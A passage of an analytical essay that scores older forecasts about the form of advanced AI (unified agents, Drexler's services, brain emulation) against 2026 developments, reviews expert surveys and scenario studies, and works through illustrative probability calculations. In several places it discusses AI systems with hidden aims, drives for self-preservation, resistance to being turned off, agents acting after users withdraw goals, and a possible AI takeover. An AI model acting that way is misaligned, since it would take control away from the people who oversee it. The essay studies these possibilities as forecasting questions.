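People kept the role that Drexler had predicted for them. They still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy systems, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would still work under human supervision, but one system would do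 much of the work that Drexler expected to be divided among many tools.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the employee standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, accept their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

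These weaknesses are a problem for both unified agents and distributed services. A unified agent that ran a company for years would need to recognise when its own work was poor, and the critics in Drexler's flood project would also need to recognise poor work. For now, people have to supply that judgment. This is a reason to keep them in charge, but it may not remain one as models improve.

### Personal agents and specialised systems

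Personal agents are the closest thing to a unified agent that ordinary people can buy. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, and can start these tasks without being asked each time. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

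Dots don't fully match either forecast. Someone might give a personal agent a goal with no natural end, such as keeping household bills low, but the goal still comes from the user, who can withdraw it.

Specialised systems are also widely used. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The cars still have trouble with unusual situations. In November, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

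AI also helped in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

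Both are good examples of Drexler's services, because each system has one job and outsiders can measure its performance. That makes them easier for a regulator or hospital to approve. But the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show whether a general model would have read the scans just as well.

### Scoring the expectations

The table scores each expectation against AI as of early December 2026. "Contradicted" means that development so far has gone against the expectation, although that could still change.

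| Picture | Expectation | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Bostrom: one project gains a "decisive strategic advantage" | Undecided | Several developers are close together, but none has built the superintelligence his argument concerns |
| Agents | Yudkowsky: developers can't read the system's preferences | Borne out | Researchers still have to infer models' aims from experiments |
| Agents | Yudkowsky: parts of one system modify the rest during training | Contradicted | AI speeds up AI research mainly by writing code and running experiments for people |
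| Agents | Yudkowsky: "a little agent inside plotting" | Undecided | Training can produce aims nobody asked for, but experiments haven't established that those aims last |
| Services | Drexler: people move to describing tasks and judging results | Borne out | OpenAI's researchers increasingly work this way |
| Services | Drexler: one system can't usefully cover all human knowledge | Contradicted | Single models now work across most fields |
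| Services | Drexler: no generic system takes on medical research as one task | Undecided | General models do parts of the work, and people still divide it up |
| Services | Drexler: weak incentives to build AGI agents | Undecided | Companies compete to sell general agents, but he meant agents that modify themselves and direct their own work |
| Emulation | Hanson: emulations arrive before other human-level AI | Contradicted | Language models do much skilled work, while nobody has convincingly emulated a worm |
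| Emulation | Hanson: other AI needs centuries at its past pace | Contradicted | The longest tasks that agents can finish grew about eightfold in 2026 |

Neither correct forecast strongly supports the view it came from. Drexler also wrote that deep-learning methods "are opaque and may remain so", so Yudkowsky being right about opacity doesn't favour agents over services. Someone who expected a unified agent could also accept Drexler's correct forecast as a description of an earlier stage, since on that view people would supervise weaker systems before a stronger one escaped their control.

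The predictions about emulation were the riskiest of the three sets, and they have been the least accurate. Epoch's models are much closer to matching an employee than any emulation is to reproducing the behaviour of a mouse. By a strict standard, Hanson's predicted order of arrival could still be called undecided, because no AI yet matches people at everything.

Some forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong. Drexler wrote that broad superhuman services "will (or readily could)" come before superhuman agents. If agents came first, a defender could still argue that services readily could have. His report also describes automated research as "compatible with both strong and weak centralization", which fits the small number of leading companies but would also have fit hundreds. According to Kokotajlo, Drexler had for years forecast a "singularity", a point at which AI transforms the world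 beyond recognition, in 2026. That forecast has a date, but without a definition of "singularity" people could argue about whether it came true.

The phrase "AGI agent" causes the same difficulty. If it covers any general system that acts for its user, Dots and Muse contradict the claim that incentives to build AGI agents were weak. If it covers only self-modifying agents with open-ended goals, almost any product a company sells will count as a service. Drexler meant the narrower kind, but if his forecast is right only because of that definition, it shouldn't get credit for predicting the market.

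Forecasters can also easily get credit for predictions that nearly everyone made. Barnett praised Drexler for foreseeing that developers would still use deep learning. A reader objected that a forecaster's record means little without a comparison with other forecasters. Barnett agreed and added that people rarely make predictions clear enough to score. Cotra's forecast was clear enough because it named a measure, a date, a best guess and a range, and within two months she could tell that it was too low.

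### Why both camps claim the record

The same model can be cited as evidence for either the agent forecast or the services forecast. GPT-6.2 Astra can translate a letter for one customer and spend days on a programming job for another. People who expected agents point out that one system can do both and works for long periods without help. People who expected services point out that each customer set a task and received a result. Both descriptions are accurate, because the first is about what the model can do and the second is about how people use it.

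The number of models is similarly ambiguous. Adoption figures can't settle the dispute between Kokotajlo and Barnett over copies, because a billion people might use one agent that is waiting for an opportunity to do harm, or one harmless service.

The breadth of single models is strong evidence against the version of the services model in which developers build general ability by combining narrow systems, though not against the idea of AI systems doing bounded tasks. The way OpenAI speeds up research is evidence against a single system that rewrites itself in isolation, at least up to the present level of ability. That evidence would be weaker if the planned AI researcher also chose its own research questions.

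Demand for personal agents is evidence about Drexler's claim that services would meet people's practical needs. Millions of people have signed up for software that acts on their behalf, so many customers evidently want more than a menu of options. It is less clear whether they also want an agent that works towards a goal for years. The products are only a few months old, and people who sign up may use them only for small tasks such as booking a restaurant.

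Sales figures and benchmarks mostly leave out the most informative facts about goals. If personal agents kept acting on a goal after users had withdrawn it, or pursued the same unrequested aim for many unrelated users, that would be much better evidence for the agent picture than another doubling of the time horizon. OpenAI and Meta could look for this behavior in the records of their agents, which run for months and serve people with very different wishes.

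## What expert surveys and scenario studies say

Records like these may take years to build up. In the meantime, forecasters can ask AI experts what they expect. Researchers who survey these experts usually ask when AI will reach some level of ability. Fewer have asked what form it will take, and their questions differ so much that two surveys can seem to conflict even when the respondents hold the same views.

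### How morphological analysis works

One way to study form is general morphological analysis, a method for laying out every combination of answers to several questions at once. Analysts list the dimensions of a problem, give each dimension a few possible conditions, and remove the combinations that don't make sense. A small version for transformative AI might look like this:

| Dimension | Conditions |
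|---|---|
| Form | Unified agent, many services, genetically enhanced people |
| Who can build the leading systems | One developer, several, almost anyone |
| Length of the transition | Under a year, several decades |

These conditions combine into 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 futures. Genetically enhanced people can't transform the world in under a year, because they first have to grow up. That removes three futures, one for each answer about who builds the leading systems. A single unified agent also fits badly with a world where almost anyone can build a leading system, which removes two more and leaves 13.

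Someone who thinks one agent could suppress all its rivals would put those last two back. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, separates logical contradictions from combinations that analysts merely find implausible, and warns analysts to take care when their values lead them to exclude a future. Ritchey reports that these checks can shrink a typical problem by 90% or even 99%, so which futures remain can depend heavily on who does the checking.

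A scenario study follows one combination in detail. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, traces a path from the AI of 2025 to systems that improve themselves. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), supporters of such stories argue that critics then have to name the step they find implausible, while sceptics reply that plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Morphological analysis includes the alternatives, but it doesn't establish how likely any of them is.

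### Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's scores

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied the method to AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They used 14 dimensions, including capability, speed of change, competition between countries and the region where advanced AI first appears. They counted 47 conditions across these dimensions but listed 46 in their results. Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, which makes 4<sup>4</sup> × 3<sup>10</sup>, or 15,116,544, complete combinations.

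The researchers asked experts to rate each condition's likelihood and its impact on society and security. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood and 42 on impact, where higher scores mean more danger. Two of the dimensions directly concern the form of AI.

| Dimension | Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Little progress | 27 | 41 |
| Capability | Moderately general systems | 62 | 47 |
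| Capability | An ecology of interacting AI systems | 66 | 32 |
| Capability | AGI able to improve itself | 51 | 74 |
| Who develops it | Almost anyone, through open networks | 49 | 40 |
| Who develops it | Leading companies in several countries | 66 | 56 |
| Who develops it | One laboratory or government programme | 38 | 75 |

Respondents rated the ecology, which Kilian and colleagues describe as a variation on Drexler's model, as more likely than AGI and much less dangerous. They also considered development by several leading companies much more likely than by one.

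Respondents rated each condition separately by choosing a phrase such as "likely" or "even chance", and the researchers turned the phrases into numbers and averaged them. The scores therefore don't have to add up to 100. The four capability scores add up to 206 and the three for developers to 153. The conditions also overlap, so someone who expects an ecology of AI systems in the 2030s and AGI in the 2050s can rate both as very likely without contradiction.

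An average also hides how much respondents disagree. A score of 51 for AGI could mean that everyone chose "even chance", or that half firmly expected AGI and half dismissed it.

Kilian and colleagues then averaged the scores of pairs of conditions. AGI scored 51 for likelihood and a fairly fast, competitive transition scored 55, so the pair scored 53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both happening could not exceed 51%, and it would be about 28% if they were independent. A program then grouped pairs with similar scores, and the researchers used the groups to write four scenarios. Conditions could be grouped together because people rated them alike, even if neither made the other more likely. In the scenario with a powerful AGI agent, for example, the agent appears outside the West during an arms race. The paper is more useful as a list of possibilities than as a ranking of complete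 futures.

### What the respondents were rating

The wording of the conditions makes the gap between 66 and 51 harder to interpret. The published definition of AGI includes the ability to improve itself until it becomes superintelligent, so someone who expected a machine as general as a person but doubted it could do this might have given AGI a low score. The definition also does not mention lasting goals, so it could cover a general system without them.

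The alternative to AGI also changed between versions. In the paper, it is an ecology of interacting systems and agents that adapt and evolve. In one version of the survey form, headed *Instructions*, it is a set of systems called "AI services", which are superhuman at most tasks but each confined to one field. The paper's version is closer to patchwork AGI, and the form's is closer to Drexler's bounded services. If some respondents rated one and some the other, the score of 66 combines ratings of two different scenarios. The form also gave two scales for converting phrases into percentages, with "very likely" starting at 80% on one and 91% on the other.

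Kilian and colleagues sought survey respondents at universities, AI companies' safety teams and organisations concerned with existential risk, and among machine-learning researchers and risk analysts, some of them in defence and intelligence. They also recruited through online forums. In an April 2022 LessWrong post, *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian invited readers to complete an anonymous form on which they could skip any question. Respondents rated their own expertise and answered before ChatGPT was released. People who already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part.

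Kilian acknowledged in the comments that the survey was "rather ambiguous", and the form included a note to respondents that it was "not meant for forecasting". The results reasonably support the claim that people interested in AI risk in 2022 took distributed AI at least as seriously as a single AGI, but they are weak evidence about which is coming.

### Interviews with 17 safety experts

When GPT-4 was a leading model, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts to describe the first AI that could do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than people. Seven expected something not radically different from the language models of the time, probably larger, with better reinforcement learning and extra software for making and carrying out plans. Four expected something quite different. The other six did not necessarily disagree with either group, because the interviewer did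 not cover every topic with everyone.

The seven predicted a technology that could support either agents or services. David Krueger, one of the interviewees, imagined many neural networks that communicate and sometimes operate as a single large one, which doesn't fit neatly into either category.

Another interviewee, Daniel Filan, warned against assuming that AGI will resemble the latest AI success. He said that many people had expected it to look like AlphaGo not long before. He also compared giving Google unlimited human-level language models to letting it hire endless graduates. The company would soon run out of people to supervise them, which would give it a strong reason to automate supervision too. Ngo's question about who would coordinate Drexler's services concerns the same problem.

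Two of the experts discussed whether one AI agent or many would end up in control, and both thought one was more likely. Two people are too few to show what the field believes, but their reasons can reveal a possibility that a questionnaire would miss.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about goals more directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a major machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For three of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

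| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that humans could turn it off and that others exaggerated the danger. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect it to have drives for self-preservation and to worry about catastrophe.

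The clusters group answers that tend to go together, but they don't divide the experts into two camps. Field's diagram links any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents could hold mixed views.

Judging by the group averages, the experts disagree more about control than about goals. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect drives for self-preservation, but they were far more doubtful that people could always turn AI off. The phrase "controllable tool" also combines two separate claims, that AI has no goals of its own and that people can turn it off. An AI service that runs a country's payments could have no goals and still be very hard to turn off, because so many people would depend on it.

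These comparisons rest on few people. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten respondents, and most came through a single fellowship programme. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas. They may be less worried because they haven't encountered the arguments, or they may not read about AI risk because they find it implausible.

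### How many developers will lead in 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked a newer panel a different question about form. Between April and June 2026 it collected 362 responses, mainly from its own members and partner institutes. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to be concentrated in 2035 and 54% expected it to be widespread.

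Respondents answered on a slider from 0 (two or three "actors" able to build frontier systems) to 100 (dozens). Only 10% chose a number between 40 and 60. In a shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents held two incompatible views of the technology. They suggest that some expected progress to keep requiring larger models and more computing power, which few organisations could afford, while others expected new algorithms or chips to make frontier models small and cheap enough for many organisations to build.

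Respondents may also have split partly because they read the word "actors" differently. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, did not define the term. Suppose three American and three Chinese companies lead the field in 2035. A respondent who counts countries will see two actors and move the slider to the concentrated end, while one who counts companies will see six and may put it somewhere else. A later question's options included an American–Chinese "duopoly" and a world with five or more actors at or near the frontier, which might lead people to think of countries.

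Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or over, the largest group. If the three groups had been equal in size, about 49% would have expected concentration, leaving only a slim majority for widespread development. Only 17% of those who gave their profession worked mainly in AI or computer science, so the panel knows more about international politics than about what makes models cheaper.

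Different definitions may help explain why the CFR figures look more favourable to concentration than those of Kilian and colleagues, whose respondents gave centralised development a score of only 38. In that study, "centralised" meant one laboratory or government programme. Someone who expected three companies in different countries to lead would choose "leading companies in several countries" there, which counts against concentration, but would choose the concentrated end of CFR's slider.

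Neither question establishes how many agents there will be, because the number of companies and the number of models are both poor guides to that.

### A map of the disagreement

People can choose the same answer for different reasons. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram, *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, to help researchers find those reasons. Each box contains a question, such as whether a collection of modular AI systems would be more competent than one integrated system with the same resources. Arrows between boxes, marked "yes", "no" or "defer", show that one answer gives some support to the next without strictly implying it.

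Field's survey would record the same answer from two experts who reject, for different reasons, the statement that future AIs will be tools without goals. On the map, one might answer yes to "Incentive for agentive AGI?" because she thinks agents will earn more than services. The other might think companies would rather sell services, but answer yes to "Incidental agentive AGI?" because he expects training to produce unintended goals.

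They should respond differently to new evidence. If a large trial found that services matched agents on cost and quality, she should become less confident that agents will take over, while he would have little reason to change his mind. If researchers showed that long training on varied tasks left models with no lasting goals, he should reconsider and she might not, because companies could still build such agents on purpose.

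The central question on the map is whether the first AGI will be best understood as a "unitary, unbounded, goal-directed agent". The question combines three properties, so someone who expects one system with a bounded goal can't answer with a simple yes or no. The option to defer is useful because some researchers think nobody understands agency well enough to answer. But the map was not meant to cover every argument, and it doesn't show how much weight each one deserves.

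### How wording and forced choices change the answers

A disputed question about AI progress shows how easily a survey can go wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. It asked respondents what percentage of the panel would, at that point, choose each description as the best match for what had happened.

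Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario to choose. Bouchard worried that the choices would also raise people's estimates by making this much progress look like the minimum.

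One of the report's authors replied that anyone expecting less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The programming part of that scenario no longer looks ambitious, since by late 2026 agents could finish some software tasks that take a person a week. But a vote for "slow" could still come from someone who expected that scenario or from someone who expected no progress at all.

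Bouchard also noticed that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally stated that experts gave slow progress a 28% chance, but the question had asked them to predict a share of votes. Suppose a respondent believes there is a 25% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it isn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average forecast of the vote is:

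0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

A respondent's belief about AI could be 25%, her average forecast of the panel's vote 30%, and the vote result she considers most likely 10%. Nobody can tell from a single number which of these she meant. The institute asked about a later vote so that it could score and reward accurate predictions even if people still disagreed about what "rapid" meant. After the criticism, it changed its report to describe the answers as predicted shares of the panel.

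Other effects of wording can be far larger. Bouchard cites a survey in which the median date for advanced AI differed by 69 years depending on whether researchers asked about automating "tasks" or "occupations". In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It fell to 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. The author who replied to Bouchard thought this problem was specific to very small probabilities, so answers about the form of AI might not shift nearly as much. Researchers could test this by giving different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups.

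Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios but asked people for their own probabilities. This removed the confusion about votes, though people who expected stagnation still had to place it under "slow". The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Because respondents also forecast the economy separately for each scenario, the researchers could compare two sources of disagreement. They found that experts differed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

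A survey about the form of transformative AI could separate its questions in the same way. Researchers could ask each expert to divide 100 points among "one leading system", "a few", "many" and "none of these", and then ask how likely the systems in each case would be to have goals that outlast their tasks. This would let experts say that they expect a single general model with no lasting goals, an answer that none of these surveys clearly offered.

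## How to put probabilities on competing pathways

Anyone who divides 100 points among several forms of AI has to decide how strongly to favour the most likely one. Two LessWrong users discussed this in 2019, under Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report. One welcomed Drexler's challenge to the assumption that powerful AI would be a unified agent. But this user couldn't justify high confidence in the services model either, because too many other things might happen, including brain emulation, strong biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and a merging of biological and artificial intelligence.

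The other user agreed, but thought services were more likely than any single alternative. Drexler was mostly extending past trends, whereas the alternatives needed something qualitatively new. Emulation, for example, required a complete map of how a brain works, which nobody had achieved even for a worm. But services were probably not more likely than all the alternatives combined.

### The likeliest picture can still be improbable

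Adding unified agents to the reader's four alternatives makes five alternatives to services. If, for illustration, services have a 40% chance and the five alternatives split the other 60% equally, each alternative has a 12% chance. Services are then more than three times as likely as any one alternative, but there is a 60% chance that something else happens. A government that prepared only for services would be preparing for the most likely outcome, but it would probably be unprepared for what actually happened.

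Which pathway ranks as most likely also depends on how the forecaster groups them. Biological enhancement, brain interfaces and merging with machines, at 12% each, could be grouped as "enhanced humans" with 36%. Adding emulation, also at 12%, would make "human minds" the most likely category at 48%, even though only the grouping has changed. Equal shares are also unrealistic. Forty years of work on the worm C. elegans suggest that emulation deserves much less than 12%, and most of the difference could go to unified agents.

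### Whether trends beat novelty

Arithmetic supports the preference for trends. If a route needs three independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance, it has a one-in-eight chance of success. A route that needs no breakthroughs avoids this reduction, though it still depends on the trend continuing.

Since 2019 the rule has held up well as a reason to doubt emulation, which still lacks the breakthroughs it needs. It has been less useful for predicting what AI would look like, because forecasters have to choose which trend to extend. Extending the spread of narrow products would have led them to expect more of the same, while extending the growth of neural networks would have given them a better chance of foreseeing general models. Drexler himself wrote in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023) that language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

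Trends have also been a poor guide to speed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his forecasts from March 2025. He had correctly expected continued progress from larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and better software around the models. But he had also extended the trend to predict AI's abilities at the end of 2026, and those predictions were too modest. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, did worse than AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that their six-month predictions would have been fairly accurate with a range of six to 18 months.

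The rule also no longer clearly favours services over agents. The 2019 reply assumed that a unified agent would arrive before services only if someone found "the one true learning algorithm", but by late 2026 there was an established trend towards agents that work for longer without help. Lasting goals are the part of a unified agent that might still require something new.

### A race between three technologies

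A forecaster can estimate which technology will come first by giving each one a rate of arrival. Illustrative rates might be 0.15 a year for transformative AI, 0.01 for human enhancement and 0.005 for brain emulation. "Arrival" means reaching the scale of an industrial revolution, so the birth of one edited baby would not count. The AI rate covers both unified agents and services.

A constant rate of 0.15 means that, as long as AI hasn't arrived, the chance of its arriving in the next short interval is 0.15 times the length of that interval in years. Over a whole year the chance is slightly lower, at 13.9%, because AI can arrive only once. If the three technologies develop independently, the chance that none has arrived after *t* years is e<sup>−0.165*t*</sup>, where 0.165 is the sum of the rates. Adding up AI's chance of arriving first at every moment gives:

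chance that AI comes first = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.01 + 0.005) ≈ 91%

Enhancement comes first about 6% of the time and emulation about 3%.

These figures imply that enhanced people could transform the world next year, which is impossible if they first have to grow up. If enhancement can't arrive for at least 20 years, only AI or emulation can arrive in that time, and the chance that neither does is e<sup>−0.155 × 20</sup>, or 4.5%. Enhancement has its original 6% chance of coming first only in those cases, so its overall chance falls to about 0.3%.

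A halt to AI development has the opposite effect. Suppose governments stop all progress towards transformative AI for 20 years. If we ignore the lead time for enhancement, the chance that neither enhancement nor emulation arrives during the halt is e<sup>−0.015 × 20</sup>, or 74%. The original race then resumes, so AI's share is 0.74 × 0.91, or about 67%.

| Illustrative case | AI first | Enhancement first | Emulation first |
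|---|---|---|---|
| No lead time, no halt | 90.9% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| 20-year lead time for enhancement | 96.5% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 20-year halt to AI | 67.3% | 21.8% | 10.9% |
| 20-year lead time and 20-year halt | 82.3% | 5.5% | 12.3% |
| 20-year lead time and 30-year halt | 70.8% | 13.1% | 16.1% |

The last two rows matter most to people who want a halt so that enhanced humans can arrive first. If enhancement takes 20 years, a 20-year halt ends just as enhancement becomes ready. Enhancement's 5.5% chance is far better than 0.3%, but all the benefit comes after the halt. Extending the halt by ten years would more than double that chance.

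AI might arrive very quickly once a halt ended, because computer chips would have improved in the meantime. That would raise AI's share, but in the case with a 20-year halt and no lead time, the share couldn't exceed 74% even if AI arrived the day after the halt ended, because there would already have been a 26% chance of something else arriving first.

The independence assumption is harder to defend. Different routes can run in parallel and help one another, so a halt that kept powerful AI out of brain research would probably slow emulation too. Constant rates also leave out progress, since a project that has just solved its hardest problem should have a better chance of succeeding next year than it had last year.

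The low rates for enhancement and emulation are also guesses. In *Biological superintelligence*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said there was a general consensus that neither mind uploading nor good brain interfaces were likely to arrive before AGI, but had no citations to hand. A forecaster who doubled both rates would still give AI an 83% chance, assuming no lead time or halt.

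### When forecasters expect AI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier, though they felt somewhat more confident in them.

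The November update was much more dramatic. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance to an effect that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's fast assumptions.

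The update's forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that would serve a company better on its own than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development by much.

In one method, Lifland and colleagues ran many simulated futures and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the speedup had been growing more slowly in the futures that met both conditions. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

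This filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it relies on the same model that gave the outcome a low probability. If fewer than 4% of simulations match what happened, the assumptions behind those few may be unusually accurate, or the model may have left out something important and they match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors and reached no firm conclusion.

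Some other forecasters are close to this view, while others are much more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

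Earlier in the year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported on a less ambitious milestone, 80% success at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
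| Mowshowitz | AI better than the best human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 80% success at eight-hour software tasks | Median 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 80% success at eight-hour software tasks | Median 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, public | 80% success at eight-hour software tasks | Median 2037 |

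AI may already have reached the milestone in the last three rows, because recent models can finish some tasks that take a person a working week.

Most of these forecasts cover when AI will reach an ability, but not whether it will have goals. A superhuman researcher could be one agent or an automated research industry of the kind Drexler described. Mowshowitz lists other events people sometimes mean when they give a date, including humans dropping out of AI research, a point of no return and a visible takeover by AI. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover within six to 12 months. This forecast concerns form as well as time, because a takeover requires systems that act against human wishes.

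AI's arrival date does affect its chance of coming before enhancement and emulation. If a forecaster moves her median date for AI from 2031 to 2028 and keeps the other illustrative rates, AI's chance of coming first rises from 90% to 96%. With a median of 2050, that chance would be only 66%. These calculations convert a median of *m* years into a constant rate by dividing 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, by *m*.

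### Updating between agents and services

New evidence should change the odds between two pictures according to how much better one of them predicted it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, expresses this as:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if agents is right / chance of the evidence if services is right)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 2:3 between agents and services, which means 40% for agents and 60% for services if no other outcome is possible. All the numbers in this example are invented.

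Researchers then find that a new model pursues the same unrequested aim across unrelated tasks. The forecaster thinks there was a 60% chance of this finding if the agent picture is right and a 20% chance if the services picture is right, a ratio of 3:1. The odds become 2:1 in favor of agents, or a 67% probability.

Later, a large study finds that companies still give nearly all their AI systems bounded tasks and have people approve the results. The forecaster would have given this a 30% chance under the agent picture and 60% under the services picture, a ratio of 1:2. The whole calculation is:

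2/3 × 3/1 × 1/2 = 1

The two findings largely offset each other, but together they still favour agents by 3:2, which raises the forecaster's probability for the agent picture from 40% to 50%. The second finding would have needed a ratio of 1:3 to cancel the first exactly. The order in which the findings arrive doesn't affect the final probability.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1:9 would move to 1:6 on the same evidence, or about a 14% probability for agents. Two people can therefore agree about every experiment and still end up with different probabilities.

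Many impressive facts should barely change the odds. If general models becoming very good at mathematics was 90% likely under both pictures, the likelihood ratio is 1:1 and the odds don't change. Supporters of either picture can correctly call such a result "consistent with" their view, but it is evidence for that view only if it was less likely under the other.

### When categories overlap

Probabilities have to add up to 100% only if the outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. "A single general model" and "AI services" overlap, because one general model can perform every service. Another reader in the 2019 discussion suspected that generality and goal-directedness were independent. Someone could replace the algorithm inside each of Drexler's services with one excellent general-purpose learner without making any service more of an agent.

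The simplest remedy is to estimate the properties separately. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that one general model, or copies of it, will do most of the work at 70%. If it does, she puts the chance that it has lasting goals at 30%. If many different systems do the work, she puts the chance that they pursue lasting goals as a group at 20%.

| Illustrative outcome | Calculation | Probability |
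|---|---|---|
| One general model with lasting goals | 0.7 × 0.3 | 21% |
| One general model without them | 0.7 × 0.7 | 49% |
| Many systems with lasting goals as a group | 0.3 × 0.2 | 6% |
| Many systems without them | 0.3 × 0.8 | 24% |

She gives general models a 70% chance of winning but a unified agent only a 21% chance. If she had started with a choice between "AGI" and "services", she might have put the whole 70% under "AGI" and later mistaken it for the probability of a unified agent.

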